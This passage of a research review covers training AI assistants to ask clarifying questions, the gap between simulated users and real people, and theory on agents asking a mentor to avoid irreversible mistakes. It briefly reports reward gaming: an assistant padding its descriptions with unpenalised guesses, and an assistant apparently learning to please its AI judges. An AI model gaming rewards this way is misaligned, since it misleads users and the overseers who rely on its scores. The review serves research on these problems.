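M R and colleagues trained one assistant with a patient user, who answers every question, and another with an impatient user, who may stop at any point. They tested both assistants and the untrained model on 78 new requests. The table shows the average share of hidden facts included in the final description. In the last two columns, the assistant could ask one question per hidden fact.

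| Assistant | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% | about 28% |
| Trained with the patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with the impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

The first column shows how much an assistant can recover by guessing. Training with the patient user didn't improve guessing, so the rise from 27.7 to 78.2 percent came from the conversation. Asking questions added about 65 percentage points for this assistant and 13 for the untrained model.

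The untrained model did no better with the patient user than with the impatient one, even though the patient user answered more questions, so its later questions apparently added almost nothing. The trained assistants kept finding new facts, so they scored about 10 points lower when the user cut the conversation short.

### Training with an impatient user

The impatient user decides in advance how many questions to answer. If the assistant plans to ask B questions, the chance that the user answers b or fewer is

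(b ÷ B)^1.5

With four planned questions, the user stops after the first one 12.5 percent of the time and answers all four 35 percent of the time. The user has the same patience in all 32 attempts at a request, so an attempt can't score well just because it got a more patient user.

M R and colleagues expected training with the impatient user to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. The results show no sign of a benefit. Even when the test user was impatient, this assistant recovered about 3 points less than the one trained with the patient user, though the difference could be chance because each kind of training was run only once.

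The assistant seems to have adapted differently, by writing longer final descriptions. They were about 130 words longer than the untrained model's, while training with the patient user barely changed their length. It also recovered the most facts without asking anything. An assistant that can't count on getting answers can earn more reward by adding plausible guesses to its description, and the reward doesn't penalize wrong guesses.

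### Longer questions and early stopping

Training also made the questions 22 to 37 words longer on average when the number of questions was fixed, and the answers 7 to 10 words longer. This is unsurprising, because the reward is based on recovered facts and does not penalize length. A longer question can cover more of a topic and is more likely to touch on a hidden fact. But longer questions and answers also take more of the user's time, so the gain in facts recovered per question overstates the gain per minute.

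In another test, the assistants could decide when to stop asking, with a limit of two questions per hidden fact. The requests averaged about 8.6 hidden facts. With a patient user, the assistant trained with that user asked about 6.7 questions, and its recovery fell from 78 to about 70 percent. The one trained with the impatient user asked about 3.8, and its recovery fell from 76 to about 63 percent. Both did much better than the untrained model, which rarely chose to ask anything.

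The assistants stopped asking while their questions were still useful, which was too early by the standard of the reward. A user might disagree, since the reward has no penalty for a seventh question. The assistants could have learned when to stop if training had let them choose and had penalized each question.

### The study with 76 people

M R and colleagues then tested the assistant trained with the patient user on 76 people. Each person recreated six photographs, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. For each photograph, they wrote their own request while looking at it, then answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The program drew the picture once, after the questions ended.

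| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one drawn from the person's first request alone. The gain was nearly twice as large with the trained assistant, but both gains are small on a scale where identical pictures score 1. A program measured the similarity and nobody rated the pictures, so the study doesn't show whether people would have noticed the improvement.

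People finished 94 seconds sooner with the trained assistant because they answered fewer questions. They gave 2.09 fewer answers, and each additional answer was associated with about 46 extra seconds, which accounts for roughly 97 seconds. M R and colleagues found no real difference in time between the assistants when rounds had the same number of answers. People read and wrote more text in total with the trained assistant.

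It isn't clear why people stopped sooner. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, which would be a sign of good questions. But long questions could also have tired them. The trained assistant tended to ask broad questions, such as what the background should include, while the untrained one asked narrower ones, such as what colour the lanterns were. People gave fuller answers to the broad questions, which may have made them feel finished earlier or tired them.

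The benefit was clearest when people answered three to five questions. With no answers or only one, the two assistants did about equally well, which again suggests that the benefit came from the conversation. The participants had an unusually clear idea of what they wanted because the photograph stayed on the screen, whereas an ordinary user who asks for a picture of a family breakfast may not have decided what should be on the table.

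### Rewarding each question

In M R and colleagues' method, the model receives a reward only after the final description, and every question in an attempt shares that reward. Li and colleagues instead give each question its own reward in CIGAsk, a September 2026 method for training a model to ask about ambiguous financial queries. CIG stands for counterfactual information gain.

A second language model, which never changes during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward for the question is

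0.3 × (log P(correct | with the reply) − log P(correct | without the reply))

In one example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" without saying that they mean the 2019 figure, and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Suppose the fixed model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.4. If the assistant asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the reply raises the probability to 0.8, the reward for the question is 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21. An untrained assistant asked for "more context" instead. The user only repeated the name of the figure, and the assistant gave a wrong answer. A reply like that would leave the probability near 0.4, so the reward would be almost zero.

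The reward can be negative if the reply makes the correct answer less likely. The training algorithm also compares each question with the others that the model asked about the same query, so the model can become less likely to ask a question that helped a little if the others helped more.

Because a model that asks nothing can't earn this reward, Li and colleagues added a bonus that depends on whether people labelled the query ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. If the query is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets 0 for answering directly.

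With these numbers, asking can be the better choice even when a query is probably clear. If the model thinks a query is ambiguous with probability p, then, counting only the bonus, asking is worth 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) and answering directly is worth −0.3p, so asking is better when p is above one third. If the model also gained 0.3 for answering a clear query directly, asking would be better only when p is above one half.

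### What each reward contributed

The table shows how the two additional rewards affected the model's answers and how often it asked unnecessary questions about clear queries. The scores measure how much the answers overlap with the correct ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Rewards | Score on all queries | Score after asking | Clear queries it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 3.5% |
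| With a reward for each question | 0.736 | 0.733 | 3.6% |
| With the bonus for ambiguous queries | 0.744 | 0.700 | 16.7% |
| With both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 26.0% |

The reward for each question improved the answers that followed a question. The bonus mainly made the model ask more often, including when it didn't need to. Each row comes from one training run, so small differences may not mean much.

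The full method asks about only 26 percent of clear queries, but about six in ten of its questions would still be unnecessary because only 16 percent of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. In a hundred queries with that mix, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones (87 percent) and 22 of the 84 clear ones.

The method doesn't always produce this result. When Li and colleagues started with a different model, Gemma-2-9B, it asked a question in response to 81 percent of ambiguous queries and only 3 percent of clear ones. Its overall score was nearly as high, at 0.774. The original model also asked less often when given general-knowledge questions of a kind it hadn't trained on, doing so for 6 and 9 percent of the questions on two standard tests.

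### Why the scoring model stays fixed

Li and colleagues got better results when a fixed model, rather than the model in training, estimated how much each reply helped. Using the model in training is simpler, but it lowered the overall score from 0.795 to 0.607, below the 0.744 they got with no reward for each question. Unlike a fixed model's estimates, those of the model in training change as it learns, so the same question can earn different rewards at different times for reasons unrelated to its quality.

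The reward also depends on the simulated user replying correctly. Li and colleagues normally used GPT-4o as the user. A 7-billion-parameter model worked almost as well, with a score of 0.783, but a 3-billion-parameter model reduced the score to 0.677. With the 3-billion-parameter user, the assistant asked about only 46 percent of ambiguous queries.

The researchers checked eight conversations by hand, and the smallest simulated user gave a reply that matched its intended meaning in only one. For example, when the assistant asked which expense the user meant, the user replied "research and development" although it was supposed to mean selling and administrative costs. A reply like this makes the correct answer look less likely, so the assistant loses reward for a good question.

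### Rewarding the result or the question?

A reward for the final result measures what the user cares about, but it doesn't show which question helped. A reward for each question is more precise and can help a weaker model learn. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model asked questions at similar rates whether or not it was trained with the question reward, but it learned to ask questions that improved its answers only with that reward.

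Rewarding each question separately can give too little credit to one that makes a later question useful. In Liu and colleagues' grid game, for example, learning that Mary's toy is a red ball doesn't make either suitcase more likely to contain it, so CIGAsk's formula would give no reward for asking what the toy is. Rewarding the agent for finding the toy would encourage it to ask that question.

Qian and colleagues compared the two levels directly and found that how they scored a whole conversation consistently mattered more than how they divided rewards among its turns. To score a conversation, they could, for instance, add up its rewards or discount the later ones, which favours assistants that get to the point.

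This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' because Qian and colleagues mostly divided up progress rewards that their environments already provided, while CIGAsk adds new information about how much each reply helped. A sensible design can use both, as CIGAsk does.

### Making questions cost something

Neither kind of reward prevents an assistant from asking too much. In M R and colleagues' method, an extra question can raise the score but, apart from occasional mistakes, won't lower it. In CIGAsk, a reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.85 still earns about 0.02, even if the assistant would have answered correctly without it. Only the bonus and a maximum of three questions limit how much the assistant asks.

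Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, train an assistant to rewrite a request for a research report to fit a particular user's needs. The assistant can ask the user a question, search its memory of earlier conversations, or stop. It earns reward for covering the user's needs, minus a penalty for each question. The penalty for searching its memory is smaller, which encourages it to search before asking.

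In tests with simulated users, this assistant asked 4.1 questions on average and covered 42.5 percent of the user's needs, weighted by importance. A strong existing method asked 12.0 questions and covered 40.6 percent. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in questions came from the penalty for asking questions. Another assistant, trained on the same examples with a similar penalty but without access to the memory, asked 3.4 questions and covered 37.6 percent.

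Penalising each question can also lead the assistant to pack several questions into one. M R and colleagues' assistant already wrote longer questions when the number of questions was fixed, and a penalty per question would further encourage this. Yoon and Lee therefore also penalise repeated questions and questions that ask about several things at once. Wu and colleagues address the problem more directly by penalising the amount of text, since the user has to read all of it however many questions it is divided into.

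## Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

M R and colleagues trained each of their assistants on roughly 77,000 conversations. The people in their study took seven to nine minutes per picture, so training at that pace would have taken one person more than 9,000 hours. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) calls learning from scratch with real users impractical for this reason. It proposes training an agent with a simulated user first and then improving it with people. Recorded conversations can't fully replace a user, because they don't show how the person would have answered a different question.

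Many researchers skip the second stage. Their results show that an agent can work with a simulated user, but it may do worse with people if they behave differently from the simulation.

### Users that follow rules

The simplest simulated users follow hand-written rules. Erbacher, Denoyer and Soulier (2022), in *Interactive Query Clarification and Refinement via User Simulation*, built one for a search engine that offers two rewordings of an unclear query and asks which is better. The simulated user picks the one closer to the passage it is looking for. It is too well informed, since a real searcher hasn't read that passage yet. It is also too patient, because it answers every question, and the researchers call it "fully cooperative". Even with this ideal user, five questions barely improved the search. On the larger of two test sets, a score for how high the right passage ranked rose from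 0.209 for the original query to 0.222.

Results with rule-based simulated users can still carry over to people. In *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016) trained an agent that finds a film by asking about details such as its actors. The agent tracks how likely the user is to know each detail. A new way of searching the film database raised the agent's success rate with both simulated and real users.

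Rule-based users also tend to repeat themselves. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, had people rate six simulated restaurant customers. The two that filled in hand-written sentence templates scored 4.88 and 4.98 for sticking to their goals but only 2.4 and 2.6 for variety. A neural network that wrote its own sentences from start to finish scored 2.7 for variety and 3.18 for sticking to its goal.

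### Users that learn from examples

A network that simulates the user can contradict the goal it was given. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021) gives an example in which the simulated user's goal is to take a train from King's Lynn to Cambridge. The network answers the agent's question wrongly, so the agent keeps asking and finally offers a train from the wrong station. Training the agent and the simulated user together by reinforcement learning made such conversations smoother. But Shi and colleagues warn that two programs trained together may find ways to exploit the task.

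In Free and colleagues' maze game, the network that simulates the user answers only the kinds of questions it was trained on, and it never gets bored or leaves.

### Language models that play customers

Most recent simulated users are language models told to play a person who wants something. They are more flexible than the earlier programs, but they tend to behave like assistants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The table shows how often people and GPT-4o, one of the models tested, sent some kinds of message.

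| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated users also tended to give all their details at once. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated customer adds an email address, an order number and a date. An agent that trains only with such users gets little practice asking for missing information.

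These differences affected the results. The same agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded on 63.6 percent of tasks with people and on up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers rewrote one model's instructions to correct its known faults, some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7.

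The human result may understate how well the agent would do with real customers. The participants acted out someone else's request from written instructions, and they could misread or forget a detail a real customer would know.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern with an older agent, GPT-4o, on 18 retail tasks. They measured difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user and chose equal numbers of tasks at six levels, so the average success rate with that user was 50 percent. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2 percent. These averages are close, but the success rates at individual levels are not. On tasks the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with the simulated user, its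 success rate with people was 39.0 percent.

Some of this difference would appear even if the simulated user were perfect. Each task had only five trial runs, so some of the hardest tasks probably failed all five partly through bad luck and would do better in any new test. Running the simulated user again on the chosen tasks would have shown how much of the difference was due to luck.

The agent's success also depended on who was using it, which a single simulated user can't reveal. It succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though this age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

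Other evidence is more favourable to simulated users. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a manual check of 312 replies from a simulated user found only four errors. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' findings, because a simulated user can answer correctly and still make a task easier by answering more readily than a person would. The agent's task score also depended somewhat on which model played the user, at 39.2 with GPT-4.1 and 44.5 with GPT-5.

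*SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated users with people in 909 mathematics tutoring and document writing conversations. When the simulated users had profiles of people's backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of assistants correlated with people's at about 0.7. Such a simulated user may identify the better of two assistants even if it overestimates how well both would do with people.

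### Learning what works only with the simulated user

Suppose half of all people leave the two-box game when the agent asks a question. With a simulated user that always answers, asking is worth 0.9 and guessing is worth 0.5, so the agent learns to ask. With real people, asking is worth only 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the agent should guess.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (May 2026) found a case of an assistant whose improvement didn't carry over to people. They made two simulated users from the same 14-billion-parameter language model. The role-playing user was only instructed to act as a person with a certain aim, while the WildChat user was trained further on messages people had sent to ChatGPT, from a public collection called WildChat.

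The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with each user. Everything else was the same, including the two AI judges whose scores for the conversations were the reward. Then 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns.

| Assistant | Judges' score with role-playing user | Judges' score with WildChat user | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
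|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with WildChat user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user, but they are almost ten points apart with the WildChat user. When people compared the two directly, they preferred the one trained with the WildChat user 57.3 percent of the time. They had no clear preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the role-playing user, even though the latter had gained 20 points in training.

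Participants liked the thorough, polished drafts from the assistant trained with the role-playing user, but often found its writing stiff and full of bullet points. Training with a user that cooperates with whatever it receives probably does little to correct this style. The role-playing users' replies also stayed easy to handle as a conversation continued. The WildChat user's later messages were harder, and an assistant trained with a role-playing user handled them worse than the one trained with the WildChat user.

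The judges may be part of the cause. The assistant trained with the role-playing user also gained 12 points with the WildChat user, yet people still didn't prefer it to the untrained one. The same judges provided both the reward and the scores in the table, so the assistant may have learned to suit the judges as well as the simulated user.

Suh and colleagues showed that the choice of simulated user affects how helpful people find an assistant. They did not count the assistants' questions, so their study does not show whether that choice also affects when an assistant asks.

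### Making role-playing more realistic

Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing user. They tested the resulting assistants on real users' requests, with AI judges checking each reply against a list of requirements. The assistant met 51.1 percent of the requirements before training and 53.6 percent after training with the basic role-playing user. It met 57.7 percent when the training conversations started with a real person's message and the role-playing user had a random personality, such as an impatient one. Training with the WildChat user raised the score to 61.5 percent.

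A larger simulated user helped only when it had learned from human messages. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter WildChat user met 64.8 percent of the requirements. A role-playing user of the same size brought no statistically significant gain over the smaller one. People compared only the assistants trained with the basic role-playing user and the 14-billion-parameter WildChat user, so it is unknown whether they would notice these other improvements.

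### Training the user to pass as human

A simulated user can also learn by trying to pass as a person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, published in June, did this with a method called Turing-RL. An AI judge sees a real person's message and a generated one, and gives a score s from 1 to 7 for how likely the generated one is to be the real person's. The reward is

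(min(s, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

If the judge can't tell which is which, s is 4 and the reward is 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Without this limit, the model could earn more by writing messages that looked more human to the judge than real ones did.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. In chats with AI assistants, they picked the generated message 57 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had only learned to imitate people's messages. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50 and 41 percent. A perfect imitation would be picked 50 percent of the time, so 57 percent suggests the generated messages matched people's idea of a typical human message better than the real ones did.

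People judged the simulated user in this study only one message at a time. Wang and colleagues didn't test an assistant trained with it, so the results don't show whether a more convincing simulated user produces a better assistant. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Ditto to imitate people by giving it written criticism as well as scores. This training raised the average score on ten tests of imitating people from 0.533 to 0.726, but they didn't test an assistant trained with Ditto either.

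### Difficult users as training partners

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, measured how realistic their simulated user was and also used it to train an agent. They trained the simulated user, a 9-billion-parameter model from October, first on human conversations and then on people's explanations of why they had sent each message. Finally, they rewarded it for 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as hiding its goal, changing its requirements or refusing to clarify, when these came at suitable moments.

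They used this model to train an agent in the practice environments of Qian and colleagues, and trained another agent in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents with nine other simulated users in eight environments, three of which the agents hadn't practised in. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54 and the other 26.10. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine users, by 1.46 to 4.55 points.

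This is good evidence that the agent didn't just learn the habits of one simulated user. But all nine test users were language models, which may share habits that people don't have. Phan and colleagues' main results don't include any tests of the trained agents with people.

A simulated user can also be too difficult. If it declines requests for clarification more often than people do, an agent will learn to ask too little. Phan and colleagues therefore also compared how often one agent succeeded with different users. They report that the GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people, 82.4 to 84.4 percent with three leading language models, and about 48 percent with two smaller models not trained to simulate users. With models that were trained to simulate users, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with people.

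The 63.6 percent figure in this comparison exactly matches what Zhou and colleagues measured with people and a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, part of the roughly 20-point gap could come from the stronger agent rather than from easier users.

### Users that rate the assistant

People often carry on after a disappointing answer without saying what was wrong with it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) trains simulated users to record these reactions. Before each message, the simulated user writes a private note with a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the assistant followed the request. The rating can serve as the assistant's reward, so training doesn't need a separate judge.

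To make examples of these notes, the researchers had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read real conversations and infer what each person had thought. The notes are guesses, whereas the accounts in the existing dataset that Phan and colleagues used came from the people who wrote the messages. On the 909 conversations of *SimulatorArena*, the trained models' ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.4, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the same models without this training.

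The assistant improved only slightly. The untrained assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, met 28.8 percent of the requirements in the test that Suh and colleagues used.

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | User's own rating | 40.5% |
| Trained on human messages | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Trained with private notes | Separate judge | 41.1% |
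| Trained with private notes | User's own rating | 41.4% |

Training with any simulated user produced nearly all the gain, and the most realistic one added less than two points. An AI judge checked the replies, and no people took part. The clearest benefit was that using the private ratings more than halved the computation needed for training.

The difference between users was much larger in Suh and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that Naous and colleagues started every conversation with a real person's message, which also made the role-playing user more effective in Suh and colleagues' experiments. The two studies also used models of different sizes.

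### What a transfer test needs

To show that training with a more realistic simulated user produces a better assistant, researchers have to change only the simulated user and then test the assistants with people. Suh and colleagues did this, but they trained only one assistant with each simulated user. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the difference between the assistants was due to chance.

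A test of an agent that asks questions should also include the same kind of agent without the questions. People should bring their own problems where possible, and they should be free to ignore a question or leave. In M R and colleagues' study, 76 people could stop answering whenever they liked, but they were given a photograph to describe, and the assistant they used was trained with only one kind of simulated user.

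People also need to judge the result. Zhou and colleagues found that when the automatic score marked a conversation as a failure, participants considered it successful 70.6 percent of the time. When the score marked one as a success, they considered it a failure or only partly successful a third of the time. Some of the disagreement may be because participants didn't notice the agent's mistakes in the company's records, so a good test would report the automatic score, people's judgments, and how long people spent answering.

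Zhou and colleagues recommend having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks than the simulated user did, then checking whether the agents rank in the same order with both. The people in the test should be different from those whose conversations trained the simulated user.

Even a smaller test needs enough people to detect a realistic difference. If people truly prefer one assistant 57 percent of the time, about as in Suh and colleagues' study, researchers need about 400 independent comparisons for an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. Several choices by the same person provide less information than the same number from different people. To check whether the result also holds for different dialects or age groups, researchers would need about 400 independent comparisons in each group.

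## Can asking for help prevent irreversible mistakes?

A kitchen robot that makes the wrong drink can make another, but a surgical robot may be unable to repair a wrong cut. Most of the agents described so far practise in episodes, so one that steps on a danger tile starts a new game and can learn from the mistake. An agent that gets only one attempt has to find out which actions are dangerous without trying them, for example by asking the user.

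### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two actions the agent has never tried. One leads to "Heaven", where the reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. The agent can't tell the actions apart beforehand, and it can't leave either place.

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the agent has 1,000 steps, using the first to choose between them. If it guesses, it gets 999 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 499.5 on average. If it first asks a mentor who knows the right action, it always gets 999. Asking therefore raises its expected reward by 499.5, so it is worthwhile whenever the penalty for asking is smaller than that.

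Trial and error is dangerous even for an agent that starts well. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a choice between an action that gives a reward of 1 at every step and an action that moves the agent permanently to a state with no reward. If the agent explores by picking a random action on 1 percent of steps, it has a more than 99 percent chance of entering that state within 1,000 steps.

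*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general version of this result. An agent that is guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent eventually either destroys itself or loses so much freedom that it can no longer do so.

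Many guarantees in reinforcement learning don't address irreversible mistakes because they assume the agent can always recover. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent trapped in a permanently bad state performs perfectly, because its actions no longer make any difference.

### Regret against a mentor

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor instead. Both start in the same state and then follow their own paths:

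regret = (mentor's expected total reward) − (agent's expected total reward)

If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret over T steps is T − 1.

The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, or sublinearly. If regret grows as the square root of T, for example, it is 100 over 10,000 steps and 1,000 over a million, so the average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per step. An agent that guesses between Heaven and Hell loses about 0.5 per step however long it runs.

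The number of questions also has to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent gradually stops needing the mentor. Either goal is easy to meet alone, since an agent can have no regret by asking at every step and copying the mentor, or can simply never ask if regret doesn't matter.

### Reusing an answer in a similar state

An agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice, so it has to apply old answers to new states. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is nearly safe when the states are similar. If the mentor's action in state s′ is taken in state s instead, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe differs from what it would be with the right action by at most

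L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is a fixed number. They call this local generalization. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on two X-rays probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the assumption would hold only if the agent's measure of distance placed the two spots far apart.

The agent needs to know how far its current state is from the states it has asked about, but it doesn't need to know L.

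### The rule for asking

The agent has a default method that predicts what the mentor would do. Before following a prediction, it finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked the mentor and got the same action as the answer. If that state is within a set distance of the current one, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer, and stores it.

The agent compares its state only with states where the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. Suppose the default method suggests leaving a spot alone, but the mentor has ordered a biopsy for a nearly identical spot. Even if the agent has plenty of experience with such spots, it still asks unless the mentor has also left a similar one alone.

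Plaut and colleagues prove in three steps that this works. Each step turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first step is to take a learner that is told the right action after every time step and makes few mistakes. The agent can't ask that often, so it asks at random times and learns only from those answers. If it asks on one time step in ten, it makes about ten times as many mistakes.

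The second step adds the rule for unfamiliar states. The default method still makes mistakes, but the agent now takes a wrong action only if the mentor chose that action in a nearby state, so each mistake adds only a small risk.

The third step uses the safety guarantee to limit how much reward the agent loses. A mistake can lead the agent away from the mentor's path and make it lose up to 1 unit of reward per step for the rest of the run, so regret is at most roughly T times the total added risk. Regret grows more slowly than T as long as the total added risk shrinks in longer runs.

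The table shows how this works when a single number between 0 and 1 describes the state and L is 1. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| | 10,000 steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at random times | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Distance beyond which the agent asks | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Mistakes by the default method | 10 | 100 |
| Total added risk | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Regret per step | 0.1 | 0.01 |

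The agent makes more mistakes in the longer run, but they are much smaller because it demands a closer match before acting alone.

### The theorem and the number of dimensions

If n numbers describe the state, regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent is always below 1, so both are sublinear. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes.

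The guarantee is very weak when there are many dimensions. For n = 1, the limit on questions falls to 1 percent of steps after 100 million steps. For n = 10, it is still about 43 percent after the same number of steps, and it reaches 1 percent only after 10⁴⁴ steps. The agent has to collect answers throughout the space of possible states, and at a spacing of 0.1 that takes about ten answers in one dimension but ten billion in ten dimensions. The formula gives an upper limit, so an agent could need fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recordings of the mentor at work could supply many of the answers in advance, but they say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

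The theorem also assumes that the agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) showed that without a restriction like this, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

### Earlier guarantees

Two results from 2019 have better growth rates but allow only a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. The rates below again leave out constants and logarithmic factors. In Kosoy's rate, T stands for 1 ÷ (1 − γ), roughly how many steps of future reward the agent takes into account.

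| Result | States | Regret | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finite | T^(3/4) | T^(1/4) |
| Maillard and colleagues | Finite | T^(1/2) | log T |
| Plaut and colleagues | Infinite | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

Kosoy's agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and about its advisor. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act. If the advisor never enters a trap and chooses the best action at least occasionally, the agent can learn to do better than the advisor.

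In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019), the agent can propose a policy and see what would happen if it followed that policy. The agent needs to make very few of these requests, but a human mentor could rarely answer one without a simulator.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows for almost any environment. Its agent considers the most probable models of the world, for example those that together make up 95 percent of its belief, and picks the policy that does best in the worst of these. It tends to hand over to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better than this worst case. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor from the states it reaches, and it almost stops asking.

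Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. If nobody has ever started a fire in a laboratory, the agent probably won't start one unless the mentor does so first, even if its designers never thought of fires. However, no computer could carry out the full calculation in general.

### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

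Measuring regret against a mentor does not penalize an agent for copying the mentor's mistakes, so an agent that follows the mentor into Hell has no regret. Kosoy's guarantee instead compares the agent with the best possible policy, but the guarantee fails if the advisor ever enters a trap.

Asking a mentor "What would you do?" can be safer than asking "May I do this?" Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for the mentor to carry out by accident.

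In all these models, the user answers before anything else happens. A car on a motorway keeps moving while it waits for an answer, so it needs something safe to do, such as slowing down.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act, for a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. If every situation is far from what the agent knows, it can't learn safely, because declining gives it no information about what acting would have done. If some situations are familiar enough, it can act in those first and cautiously extend to less familiar ones. The paper proves that the agent's regret is then sublinear when the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, although this guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

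### Do agents notice that a situation is unfamiliar?

Plaut and colleagues' rule depends on the agent judging distances perfectly. The agent will ask needless questions if it overestimates them, and will act alone when it should ask if it underestimates them.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found the second kind of error in *CoinRun*, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for it. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent could let an expert program choose its next move.

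Help improved the agent's results, but an agent that asked when it was unsure of its next move usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better, and about as well as using a program that looked for unusual screens, probably because random requests brought in the expert before the agent had gone wrong.

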